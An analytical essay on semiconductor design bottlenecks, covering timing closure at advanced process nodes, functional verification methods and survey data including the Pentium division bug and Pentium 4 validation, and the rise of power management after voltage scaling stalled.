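By 2004 many people thought timing closure was a mature field, a view that Kung of IBM called a "complacent myth" in *Timing Closure for Low-FO4 Microprocessor Design*. Kung was looking ahead to 10-gigahertz processors, in which a signal couldn't cross even one block of the design within a clock cycle. Commercial processors never got that fast, but timing closure became harder anyway.

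One reason was that chips had to work under a growing number of conditions. Engineers check timing at "corners", which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. In 2015 Kahng described chips with hundreds of combinations of corner and operating mode, partly because chips had begun to change their voltage to save power.

The corners can't be reduced to one worst case, because gates and wires respond differently to voltage. In a 20-nanometre process, raising the supply from 0.7 to 1.2 volts might cut gate delay by about half but wire delay by only about 2%. Suppose that at 0.7 volts path A has 900 picoseconds of gate delay and 100 of wire delay, while path B has 600 and 350. Path A is slower at that voltage, taking 1,000 picoseconds to path B's 950, but at 1.2 volts it takes 548 while path B takes 643. An engineer who fixed only path A would still have a slow chip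 at the higher voltage.

Temperature is a similar complication because gates are slower when hot at high voltages and slower when cold at low ones. Near the crossover voltage, engineers have to check timing at both high and low temperatures.

Manufacturing added more uncertainty. Below 20 nanometres, factories build up the densest wiring layers in several steps, and small errors in any step change wire widths and spacing. Each such layer adds more corners to check. In 2002, Karnik, Borkar and De predicted in *Sub-90nm Technologies* that variation would force designers to switch to statistical methods. They were only partly right. By 2015 IBM used fully statistical timing analysis in production, but Kahng thought it seemed to "remain perpetually in the future" for the industry as a whole. Most designers instead used tables of extra margins, which had become steadily more detailed.

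A wire that switches at the same time as its neighbour can also delay the neighbour's signal, and a program needs the exact routes of both wires to calculate the effect. A gate's delay can likewise depend on whether its inputs change together, but timing libraries normally model only one input changing at a time. In Kahng's simulation of a two-input gate, the delay could be less than half the usual value when both inputs fell together. Too short a delay is also a fault, because a signal that arrives early can overwrite a register before the register has stored the previous value.

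Engineers used to finish timing closure with the easy repair of swapping cells for faster versions of the same size, which left the layout undisturbed. At 20 nanometres and below, such a swap could break a manufacturing rule about neighbouring cells and force changes to placement and routing. Timing was easier to meet on chips that could raise their own voltage when they ran slow, because engineers could check some paths under typical conditions instead of the worst ones. Even so, Kahng described timing closure as months of work that still ended with several hundred manual fixes.

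Engineers working at 7 and 5 nanometres gave Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, mixed reports about timing. Benny Winefeld of ArterisIP, which designs on-chip connections, said that gate delays were still shrinking but wire delays weren't. Mike Gianfagna of the chip-design company eSilicon thought timing closure seemed to be getting easier at the most advanced nodes and that power was now the bigger challenge. Several interviewees worked for companies that sold timing or interconnect products.

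### Did synthesis cause the problem?

Timing closure became a serious problem soon after synthesis spread. Automation may have moved the bottleneck there, but transistors were also shrinking in those years, and that alone could have made wires the limiting factor.

The earlier years of synthesis help to separate the two. Boese and colleagues recount that designers could at first safely ignore the wires and do all their timing optimisation before placement. Synthesis was already automatic then, but it didn't need to go back and forth with layout until wire delay grew. The second synthesis run that Digital planned for the VAX 9000's chips was an early, mild case of this iteration.

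The problem's later history also suggests that shrinking was the main cause. Merging the tools didn't end the problem, and difficulties kept appearing with new processes. Kahng attributed the changes in timing closure in the decade before 2015 to the race towards smaller processes and the demand for low power, neither of which came from automating an earlier stage of design.

Synthesis made slow wires harder to anticipate. A long wire would have been just as slow if an engineer had chosen the gates by hand, but an engineer who also drew the layout could have predicted the delay. The synthesis flow passed a finished netlist to a separate layout program, so nobody discovered the slow path until after layout. Letting the layout program change the gates removed some of the repeated passes between synthesis and layout without making the wires any faster, so the split between the programs must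 have been part of the problem.

It is harder to tell how much synthesis contributed by letting small teams design larger blocks, which have longer wires. The cleanest test would be to count the rounds that hand-designed and synthesised versions of the same circuit, in the same process, each took to meet timing. The experiments by Boese and Gosti and their colleagues compared synthesis methods with one another, so they can't settle this.

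Amdahl's law can't explain the extra rounds either, because it assumes a fixed amount of work and the extra rounds added more. Synthesis probably made each round quicker, since a program could produce a new netlist far faster than engineers could redraw one by hand.

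## Functional verification

Synthesis and layout both start from the RTL, so a mistake in the RTL ends up in the chip no matter how well the later stages work. Equivalence checkers can now confirm, largely automatically, that a netlist matches its RTL, but finding mistakes in the RTL itself still takes a lot of people.

### Why checking grows faster than designing

The values in a chip's registers at any moment make up its state. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so n bits have up to 2ⁿ possible states. Adding a bit takes a designer little work but can double the number of states.

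A block with 40 bits of storage has up to 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock cycles a second and reaches a new state in every cycle would take 35 years to visit them all. The finished chip, running at one gigahertz, could do it in 18 minutes. If the designers double the storage to 80 bits, their own work may roughly double, but the number of states is squared, and even the finished chip would need 38 million years. ITRS's *Design* (2001) pointed out that the problem is worse when correct behaviour depends on the order in which the states occur.

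Simulation is slow because a computer has to work through piece by piece what the chip's gates do all at once. Intel's model of the complete Pentium 4 ran at 3 to 5 clock cycles a second on Pentium III computers, Bentley reported in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* (2001). At that speed, simulating one second of a one-gigahertz chip's operation takes between six and eleven years.

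However, 2ⁿ is only an upper limit, and many of the states don't need separate checks. In the talk *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*, Baumgartner (2008) examined which kinds of growth in IBM's chips made verification harder. IBM's POWER4 had two processor cores and its POWER7 had eight, but the extra cores were copies, so engineers only had to verify one core and then how the cores worked together. Larger memories usually added little work, since most of a design works the same way whatever the memory's size. Where logic only moves data around, engineers can often check each bit separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the data's width.

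Arithmetic was harder to verify. Engineers at IBM wanted to prove that a floating-point unit, which handles numbers with fractions and was described in 15,000 lines of optimised code, always gave the same results as a simple 500-line reference model. Comparing the two directly was too hard for any program, so they split the problem into about 585 manageable cases, according to how far apart the numbers were in size. For numbers with twice as many bits, there were about 1,244 cases, and the same technique wasn't practical for any of them.

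Baumgartner thought the worst difficulties came from clever designs, such as processors that run instructions out of order or start work that may turn out to be unnecessary. ITRS also conceded that a circuit's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify. Some circuits with fewer than a hundred storage bits could not be verified by any known method, while others with thousands were easy, and simulation caught far more errors than the tiny fraction of behaviour it covered would suggest. The 2ⁿ argument is therefore a good reason to think nobody can simulate everything, but not a way to predict how many verification engineers a project will need.

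### From hand-written tests to proofs

The memory-access logic from the synthesis example lets a processor use a shared memory if its request is urgent or its timer has run out. A chip might have two processors, A and B, that must not use the memory at the same time.

The oldest method is the directed test. An engineer picks a situation, such as A making an urgent request while B is idle, and works out what should happen. The simulator runs the test and can repeat it after every change to the design. But the engineer has to think of the situation first, and habits leave some situations untested. Intel's engineers wrote more than 12,000 tests of the Pentium 4's instructions, then found that the tests exercised less than 10% of the paths through its microcode, the built-in low-level programs that carry out complicated instructions. The engineers had arranged their tests to avoid certain memory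 operations that took a long time to simulate. When they changed the tests to include these operations, they found several bugs.

In constrained-random testing, a program generates random inputs within rules that engineers write. One rule might be that a processor can't withdraw a request before getting an answer. The program can try huge numbers of combinations, including ones that nobody would have thought of. Nobody has worked out the correct outputs in advance, so engineers also have to write a checker, which is often a second model of the design.

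Engineers also need to know which situations the random tests have reached. They list the situations that matter, called coverage points, and the simulator counts how often each occurs. One coverage point might be both processors making urgent requests in the same cycle that both timers run out. If each of these four events happens independently in 1% of cycles, all four coincide on average once in 100 million cycles, which would take our simulator 28 hours at 1,000 cycles per second. An engineer who sees a zero in the coverage report can raise each probability to 50%, and the situation then occurs about once every 16 cycles. Although the program chooses the inputs, people still decide what to count, and a full coverage report can't reveal a situation they left off the list.

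An assertion is a rule written into the design or its tests, for example that A and B never have access in the same cycle. The simulator checks it in every cycle and reports the first violation. Without the assertion, the fault might not show up until a processor read damaged data thousands of cycles later, and an engineer would have to work backwards to the cause. Engineers still have to write the rules and keep them up to date. Intel attributed 2.8% of the bugs it analysed in the Pentium 4 to assertions that had been wrong from the start or that a design change had broken.

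Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a rule holds for every possible sequence of inputs. One way is induction, in which a program shows that the rule holds when the chip starts up and that no single clock tick can lead from a state that obeys the rule to one that breaks it. If both are true, the rule can never fail. The program uses logical formulas to handle many states at once, so it doesn't have to check each one individually.

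Proofs have other limits. ITRS warned that even experts often couldn't predict whether a formal tool would finish on a given design, so engineers may have to break the problem into smaller ones, as IBM's did. A proof also covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. For example, an arbiter that never lets either processor use the memory would still pass a check that the two never use it at the same time. Newer tools spare engineers from writing some of the rules by automatically checking for standard faults, such as wrongly connected blocks. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, engineers used formal tools to check their own rules on 35% of designs in 2022 and used the automatic checks on 32%.

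Emulators run tests faster, but engineers still have to choose the tests and judge the results. Each added bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can cover every state of only about ten more bits in the same time. Emulators matter most for the complete chip. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification*, a paper on a 2016 survey, reports that random tests, coverage and general formal proofs work well on blocks but become less effective on a large system-on-chip. That year 24% of projects used emulators, and about 30% used prototypes built from FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture.

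None of these methods has taken over debugging, the work of finding out why a test failed. Verification engineers spent 39% of their time on it in 2016, more than on anything else, and 41% in 2020. More automatic tests can produce more failures to investigate, so the bottleneck within verification may have moved to debugging. But the surveys didn't cover debugging before 2012, and its share of engineers' time has barely changed since. AI tools may change this. In 2026, 82.8% of respondents used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% had integrated it broadly, according to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026).

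### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 users learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Gwennap explained the fault that December in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published in the trade journal Microprocessor Report. The Pentium did a kind of long division, working out two bits of the answer in each clock cycle. It looked up a guess in a table, multiplied the guess by the divisor, and subtracted the result from what remained of the number being divided. The table had 2,048 possible entries, and Intel had accidentally left out five.

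Users could see the error in a spreadsheet. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835, but a faulty Pentium gave 4,195,579.

For random numbers, the chance of a wrong answer was about one in nine billion. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, so at two bits a cycle each division takes at least 27 cycles. Random testing would therefore have needed around 240 billion simulated cycles, on average, to hit the flaw once, about as many as Intel later simulated for the entire Pentium 4. Tim Coe, a floating-point designer at the chip company Vitesse, estimated that divisors just below certain whole numbers, such as 2.9999995, failed about once in 200,000 divisions. An engineer who knew to test only those divisors would have needed about five million cycles.

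The repair was easy and changed only the chip's metal layers. Intel and IBM disagreed about how much the flaw mattered. Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold competing processors, estimated once every 24 days and stopped selling Pentium computers. Gwennap thought IBM's reasoning was plainly wrong. He expected replacements to cost Intel less than $10 million under a policy of discouraging ordinary users from requesting them.

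Intel (1994) dropped that policy on 20 December 1994 and announced that it would replace the processor of any owner who was concerned. The company took a $475 million charge before tax, according to its *1994* annual report (1995). The Moscow Times reported in *'Minor' Chip Flaw* that Intel's profit for the quarter was $372 million.

Gwennap may well have been right about the arithmetic, but the cost depended more on how customers reacted. Intel wrote that the PC had become a standard consumer product whose buyers expected more. Those expectations would have given chip companies a reason to spend more on verification even if designs had stayed the same size and no other stage had become faster.

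According to the timeline in *Chips with Confidence*, Intel engineers also began applying formal proof methods to parts of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit in 1995 and 1996, and had verified the complete unit by 1998.

### How Intel checked the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of RTL. Intel started its validation team with ten validation engineers from the Pentium Pro, then hired about 40 people in 1997 and 20 in 1998, most of them new graduates. At one point the original team was spending a quarter of its effort on recruiting. The validation team grew to around 70 people, compared with the about 100 who had designed the whole 486.

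By tape-out in December 1999, several thousand computers had simulated 238 billion clock cycles, which a one-gigahertz processor would run in about four minutes. Intel used coverage to guide most of the random testing. It tracked almost 2.5 million conditions inside units of the chip and over 250,000 between units, and its tests reached nearly 90% of the first group and 75% of the second.

The engineers recorded 7,855 logic bugs before tape-out, a 350% increase on the same stage of the Pentium Pro:

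| How Intel found the bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating one of the chip's six main sections | 3,411 | 43% |
| Simulating the full chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal proof, equivalence checking and other methods | 492 | 6% |

People reading code found a fifth of the bugs, even though the company had thousands of computers for simulation. Testing the chip's sections separately helped partly because it could start months before a working model of the full chip existed. It also let engineers trigger specific situations that were hard to produce by running ordinary programs on the whole processor.

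Formal proof found just over 100 bugs, and Bentley believed that the other methods used before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. One was in multiplication, and random numbers would have triggered it about once in 5 × 10²⁰ attempts. Bentley thought that either this bug or one in how the chip added numbers could have led to a recall like the Pentium's. Counting bugs therefore undervalues the proofs, though nobody can check his estimate of what the other methods would have missed.

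Intel had more than 10,000 of these proofs by tape-out and had to maintain and rerun them as the RTL changed. On the later Core i7, its engineers used formal proof to check the part that executes instructions and dropped coverage-driven testing there entirely. Kaivola reported in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* that this took about twenty person-years. Proof had replaced much of the simulation but still required a large team of specialists.

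Intel's analysis of the Pentium 4's bugs shows why faster synthesis couldn't have removed them. The largest category, at 12.7%, was slips such as typing errors and careless copying. Misunderstandings between people caused 11.4%, and flaws in the processor's planned design caused 9.3%. Another 9.3% came from changes, usually made to fix other bugs or slow paths, that had side effects the designer missed. Timing closure therefore created some of the verification work, a kind of dependence between stages that Amdahl's formula leaves out.

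Bentley says that validation stayed off the critical path to tape-out, although it kept some 70 people busy for years. He was describing his own team's success, but the outcome partly supports him, since the first chips could run operating systems and Intel approved the processor for production ten months after tape-out. The project also shows how a company can keep verification from delaying a chip by spending more money. Intel started early, hired heavily and ran tests around the clock.

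### What the surveys measured

Few companies publish figures as detailed as Intel's, so most claims about the industry rest on one series of surveys. Collett International Research ran the first two in 2002 and 2004, in North America only, and the second had 201 participants. Since 2007, Wilson Research Group has run similar surveys worldwide for Mentor Graphics, now part of Siemens, keeping Collett's wording where possible. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives most of the staffing and time figures.

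The table covers chips made for a fixed design, which the surveys call IC/ASIC, and leaves out FPGAs. The staffing figures are averages of each project's peak.

| Year | Project time in verification | Design engineers | Verification engineers | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46% | 7.8 | 4.8 | – | 68% |
| 2012 | 56% | 8.5 | 8.4 | – | 67% |
| 2014 | 57% | 10.1 | 11.0 | – | 61% |
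| 2016 | 54% | 10.5 | 11.6 | 33% | 69% |
| 2018 | 53% | 10.5 | 11.0 | – | – |
| 2020 | 56% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | – | about 12 | about 12 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | about half | – | – | 5% | most |

SemiWiki's summary of the 2022 survey puts the share of time at about 70% since 2008, which contradicts the averages Foster published.

The number of verification engineers per designer rose from 0.6 in 2007 to 1.0 in 2012 and 1.1 in 2014, and then hardly changed. That ratio is well below the two or three per designer that ITRS reported for the most complex projects in 2001. Project size explains little of the difference, because even projects with more than 80 million gates averaged 17.6 verification engineers and 16.3 designers in 2020, or 1.1 to one. Perhaps ITRS was describing a handful of leading processor teams.

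Counting only verification engineers understates the work, because designers verify too. Designers spent 46% of their time on verification in 2007, 53% in 2012 and 47% in 2020. Including that time, verification took up about 67% of a project's engineering time in 2007, 76% in 2012 and 75% in 2020. These combined figures are rough because they assume that peak staffing lasted the whole project.

Logic and functional errors have consistently been the most common cause of respins. They caused 75% of respins in Collett's surveys, according to EE Times' *Using SystemVerilog for functional verification* (2005). In later surveys, these errors usually came from design mistakes and from specifications that were wrong, incomplete or still changing.

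Other causes of respins have grown, however. In the 2018 survey fewer respins involved functional or clocking errors than in 2012, yet first-silicon success was falling. Siemens' *Part 12* (2019) attributed this to signals arriving too early or too late, voltage drops in the power wiring, and problems where analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, meet digital ones. Two years later many more respondents blamed the tuning of analog circuits, and the increase persisted in 2022. Safety features contributed to 11% of respins in 2020 and security features to 10%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*. By 2026 firmware was among the causes too. A respin can have several causes, so these shares don't add up to 100%. First-silicon success can also fall without functional verification getting worse.

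### How much to trust the fall in first-silicon success

Siemens' *Part 12*, which covers the 2022 survey, reports that for about 20 years, around 30% of projects achieved first-silicon success. The rate then fell to 24% in 2022, 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

The last figure comes from the 320 participants in the 2026 survey who worked on IC/ASIC projects, so 5% is about 16 people. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

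1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 320) ≈ 0.024

The result is therefore 5% plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, or 2.6% to 7.4%. A formula better suited to small percentages gives 3.1% to 8.0%. For 2024, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) gives a sample of 597 but doesn't make clear how many of them worked on IC/ASIC projects. Even if only 300 did, the margin on the difference between the two years would be about 4.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of 9.4 points.

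But this calculation assumes that the surveys drew respondents at random from the same population, and they didn't. Up to 2022 the organisers recruited from industry lists, including members of Verification Academy, a training site that Foster co-founded. From 2024 they used a company that supplies survey participants, and screened people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) states that exact values after this change aren't directly comparable with those from 2007 to 2022. It also reports that many participants skipped certain questions in 2024.

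People who join a verification training site probably know more about verification than most engineers. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) reported that projects in the 2016 survey that used more advanced verification methods were also more likely to succeed with first silicon. The old recruitment method may therefore have overstated the success rate, and some of the drop from 24% to 14.4% may come from asking different people. Foster had also faced this problem in 2010, when one list of engineers on advanced projects dominated the responses, and he later left that year out of his figures on which methods projects used.

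The Siemens documents are also inconsistent about when the method changed. The 2024 report still described a sample drawn from several industry lists, while the 2026 paper dates the switch to the 2024 survey.

The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited participants in the same way, so their results are easier to compare. But a larger share of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators. If 20% of ordinary projects and 3% of accelerator projects succeeded with first silicon in both years, accelerators would have to grow from 33% to 88% of the sample for the overall rate to fall from 14.4% to 5%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so the change in participants would probably explain only part of the fall. It also isn't certain that harder chips do worse, since smaller designs were less likely to succeed in the 2014 and 2016 surveys.

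The fall from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2022 came before the break, which suggests something really was getting worse. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, a comment on the 2024 results, argued that there were too few leading-edge designs to explain the later drop, and said an industry-wide problem was likely.

An executive at Siemens, which sells verification tools, called the 2024 result an "astonishing and shocking drop" while the company was promoting a set of AI verification tools (Flaherty, *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*). But Siemens also published the warning about recruitment, and Foster declined to blame the 2026 result on inadequate methods or insufficient automation, although either explanation would have helped to sell tools. First-silicon success has probably fallen since 2020, but the surveys are too weak to establish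 by how much.

### A steady share of a growing job

Verification's share of project time rose from 46% in 2007 to 56% in 2012, stayed between 53% and 57% until 2020, and was about half in 2026. The estimate that includes designers' time also levelled off after 2012. If verification had kept getting harder relative to design, and teams had kept checking to the same standard, the share should have kept rising. Logic synthesis had been in common use for more than 15 years by 2007, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise between 2007 and 2012.

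A steady share could still hide a worsening problem, because managers can stop verification when money or time runs out. The extra difficulty would then show up as faulty chips instead of longer projects. Until about 2020, that didn't happen on any large scale. Chips grew, and by 2016 almost 20% of projects had more than 500 million gates, but the rate of first-silicon success stayed near 30%. Siemens EDA takes this as a sign that verification was keeping up with complexity.

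Projects kept up partly by employing more people. Including the time designers spent on verification, the average project had the equivalent of 12.9 verification engineers at peak staffing in 2012 and 16.2 in 2020. The number working on design grew at least as fast, from 4.0 to 5.5, so verification's share stayed level. These figures show verification effort growing, but they don't show verification becoming a tighter bottleneck relative to design. It may have become one since then, if functional errors turn out to account for most of the fall in first-silicon success.

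Automation probably added to the work of verification indirectly. Baumgartner observed that the number of bugs per line of RTL stayed roughly constant from one generation of designs to the next. Synthesis lets an engineer describe many gates in one line, so it should reduce the number of bugs per gate. But it also made million-line designs like the Pentium 4 practical, and at a constant rate, more lines mean more bugs to find. How much synthesis contributed to this depends on whether companies would have built such large chips without it, and Intel's experience with the 486 suggests they would have needed far bigger teams to try.

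## Power management

A chip can meet its timing, compute every result correctly and still drain its battery or overheat. In the mid-2000s, power became the main limit on processor speed because supply voltage no longer fell as transistors shrank.

### Switching and leakage

A gate uses energy each time it charges the wire and the gate inputs it drives. Gonzalez et al. (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*, give the power that a whole chip spends on switching as:

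P = α·C·V²·f

Here C is the total capacitance of the gates and wires, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity, α, is the average share of the capacitance that the chip charges in a clock cycle. With 100 nanofarads of capacitance, 10% activity, a 1.2-volt supply and a one-gigahertz clock, a chip uses 14.4 watts. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it by 10% cuts the power by 19%.

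Transistors also leak a little current when they are off, so a chip uses power even when it is idle. This leakage power equals the leakage current times the supply voltage.

Leakage depends on the transistor's threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) compared two low-power transistors, one with a threshold of 0.34 volts and one with 0.51. The second leaked a hundredth as much but carried half the current when on, so it was slower. Many chips use both kinds, with the faster, leakier ones on the slowest paths. When engineers finished timing closure by swapping in faster cells of the same size, those cells usually had a lower threshold and leaked more.

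### Why the voltage stopped falling

In 1974, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out what happens when a transistor's voltages shrink along with its dimensions, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Each gate then uses so much less power that a chip can hold more gates, and run them faster, without getting hotter. The first column below shows this for one generation in which every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4. The other two columns show what happens if the voltage stays the same.

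| Change in one generation | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Switching power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, a 50-watt chip's successor three generations later would draw roughly 400 watts. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the limit for air-cooling a processor at about 130 watts.

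The industry didn't follow Dennard's rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that processors ran at 5 volts until the mid-1990s. The voltage then fell in proportion to transistor size, staying at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre process. After that it fell slowly or not at all.

The transistor's threshold voltage limited how far the supply voltage could fall. A gate is fast only if the supply is well above the threshold, so the two have to fall together. But leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls, at a rate that depends on temperature and doesn't improve when the transistor shrinks. The two ITRS transistors fit a tenfold rise in leakage for every 85-millivolt drop in threshold. At that rate, lowering the threshold by a quarter of a volt would multiply leakage almost a thousandfold.

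Current also leaked through the insulator under the transistor's gate, which became a serious problem once the insulator was less than seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). A new insulating material introduced in 2007 reduced this leak, but lowering the threshold voltage still increased leakage through switched-off transistors as much as before.

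In 2001 the ITRS still projected that supply voltage would fall to 0.4 volts in a 22-nanometre process by 2016. The 20-nanometre process in Kahng's timing example ran at 0.7 to 1.2 volts. Even at 0.7 volts, each switching event uses about three times as much energy as at 0.4 volts.

### Intel cancels its next processors

Processors were already running hot before the voltage stopped falling. Horowitz and colleagues report that power per unit of area had risen 30-fold, mainly because designers kept finding ways to make processors faster. For example, designers divided the work into shorter steps so that fewer gates had to switch within each clock cycle. Clock frequency roughly doubled with each generation, whereas smaller transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4.

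In 2002 Intel expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 gigahertz, according to the hardware site AnandTech. By October 2003 the fastest Pentium 4s ran at 3.2 gigahertz and used about 75 watts (ACM Queue, 2003). The following May, Intel cancelled the chip's successor, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). It moved engineers to chips with two processor cores, which it planned to release 12 to 18 months earlier than scheduled, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*.

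Intel gave more than one explanation for cancelling Tejas. A spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties hadn't caused the cancellation and that the dual-core chips made more business sense. But Intel's president, Paul Otellini, said that "thermal considerations" had prompted the change of plan, and that without it the company would have hit a "power wall". CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* quotes him as saying, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." The two explanations are compatible if Intel could have manufactured Tejas but expected its successors to be too hot to sell.

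Two cores can do the same work as one while each runs at half the clock frequency. At the lower frequency, the gates can operate at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops by 15%, the two cores together use about 28% less switching power than the single core. This works only if programmers can divide the work between the cores. Intel (2005) announced in February that it had finished its first production runs of dual-core processors. By August it was promoting performance per watt instead of clock speed, according to Spooner (2005).

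### Ways to save power

Most techniques for saving power reduce one of the terms in the two power equations. Clock gating reduces activity by stopping the clock to registers that have nothing new to store. A chip with several supply voltages supplies the highest one only to the blocks that need speed. Voltage and frequency scaling lowers both when the chip has little work. Early laptops had two such settings, one for mains power and one for the battery. Power gating disconnects an idle block from its supply, which stops nearly all of its leakage.

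Design tools automated some of this work. Synthesis tools can insert clock gates wherever the RTL shows that a register sometimes keeps its old value. Horowitz and colleagues report that by 2005 the best optimisation tools could choose the supply voltage, thresholds and transistor sizes for a given circuit. But they thought the largest savings, sometimes of several orders of magnitude, came from finding a way to do the task with less computation, and no tools existed to help with that. Power gating was still only partly automated in 2011, when the ITRS listed tools for inserting it among the solutions yet to be developed.

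The same roadmap estimated each technique's effect on power. In this selection, a factor of 2 means the technique halves the power, and a factor below 1 means the technique increases it.

| Technique | Expected year | Switching power | Leakage power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-power cell libraries | Before 2011 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adjusting thresholds with a voltage beneath the transistors | Before 2011 | 1.2 | 2 |
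| Power gating | Before 2011 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Voltage and frequency scaling | Before 2011 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Several processors at a lower frequency | Before 2011 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Blocks with different clock frequencies | 2013 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Supply of 0.4 to 0.5 volts, close to the threshold | 2015 | 1.23 | 0.8 |
| All eight techniques expected from 2011 to 2025 | – | 4.66 | 0.96 |

Power gating cuts leakage tenfold but increases switching power. None of the future techniques would reduce leakage nearly as much, and together they would increase it slightly. ITRS doesn't give measurements to support these figures, and its list omits clock gating, so the figures are best read as rough expert estimates.

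### The gap between expected and tolerable power

The 2001 ITRS modelled a chip for a handheld organiser. It set the chip's power limit at 0.1 watts, which would let a 140-gram battery run the device continuously for a week, and allowed 2.1 milliwatts on standby. ITRS then calculated how much power the chip would use if designers kept adding functions without managing power any better. It defined the gap as the excess divided by the limit, so a gap of 1 means the chip uses twice the limit.

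With the faster kind of low-power transistor, the gap in 2016 would be about 23 for the chip's total power and 829 for standby power. The less leaky kind would almost close the standby gap, reducing it to 0.24, but would leave a gap of 14 in total power. Two years later, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) projected that the gaps for the faster kind would reach only about 8 in total power and 232 on standby, and not until 2018. The estimates changed too much in two years to establish how large the problem would be, but both editions found that existing methods wouldn't be enough.

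By 2011 the model chip was one for phones and similar devices. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) set its limit at 0.5 watts, though 2 watts might be acceptable in a tablet. That year's design chapter estimated that the chip already used 3.5 watts and would use 43.9 by 2026. Power per gate would fall by about two thirds, but the chip would have 41 times as many gates. With all the expected power-saving techniques, it would use 8.22 watts, still 16 times the limit. The two chapters seem to disagree on the forecast, since *System Drivers* plots the same chip's power on a chart that stops at 10 watts.

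*The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that the next edition of the roadmap found the power management challenge 20% harder. ITRS's *System Integration* (2015) still listed power management among the industry's main challenges.

### Power intent and power states

RTL describes what a chip computes but leaves out the power supplies. Designers who wanted to switch parts of a chip off therefore needed another way to tell their tools which supply fed which block. They now write this "power intent" in a separate file, usually in the Unified Power Format (UPF). The file lists the supplies, the regions of the chip that each one feeds, the combinations of on and off that the chip may use, and whether registers keep their contents when a region loses power, as Stanley-Marbell (2007) explains in *What is IEEE P1801 (Unified Power Format)?*

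Companies drew up the Unified Power Format (UPF) in less than six months, according to Tech Design Forum's *UPF delivers on power*. The first version came out in February 2007, and a rival, the Common Power Format, followed in March (Semiconductor Engineering's *A Brief History of Power Formats*). Engineers still had to deal with both in 2012, when Dobre, Hardee and colleagues' *Power Intent Formats* repeated a description of them as the "same in every intent, but different in every detail". The standards body IEEE took over UPF and has kept revising it, most recently in 2024, according to Siemens' *Accellera announces fee-free availability of IEEE Std. 1801™-2024*.

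Switching regions off creates new ways for a chip to fail. Suppose processors A and B share a memory, as in the verification example, and the chip turns B off. The wire that carries B's requests no longer has a dependable value. If the control logic reads the wire as 1, it may give the memory to B and keep A waiting. Engineers prevent this with an isolation cell, which holds the wire at 0 while B has no power. If they set the cell to 1 by mistake, simulating only the RTL won't reveal the error, because the RTL models B as always on, so the simulator must also read the UPF file.

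A chip with n regions that can each be on or off has up to 2ⁿ power states. Ten regions give 1,024 states and more than a million changes between them. Designers can avoid most of these changes by allowing only a few states. With 12 permitted states there are at most 132 changes to check, though each may involve saving registers, isolating wires and waiting for a supply to settle.

The timing of a signal between two regions depends only on the supplies of those two, so timing checks don't have to double with every added region. If ten regions each have two working voltages, there are 45 pairs of regions and four voltage combinations for each pair, or 180 cases. Engineers have to check each case at the various timing corners.

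Better software has offset some of the extra work. In *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, Kahng, Lee and Li ran versions of a timing checker dating from 2009 to 2016 on the same design, with 2 to 32 combinations of conditions. The recent versions were faster but needed more memory.

### Did automation make power the limit?

The 2011 ITRS called power consumption "the major technical problem facing the semiconductor industry". It also said the cost of design was the greatest threat to progress, and described verification as a bottleneck that had reached crisis proportions. These statements are compatible because power mainly limits what a chip can do, while verification affects how long the project takes and what it costs. Power also lengthens the schedule indirectly by requiring extra timing and functional checks.

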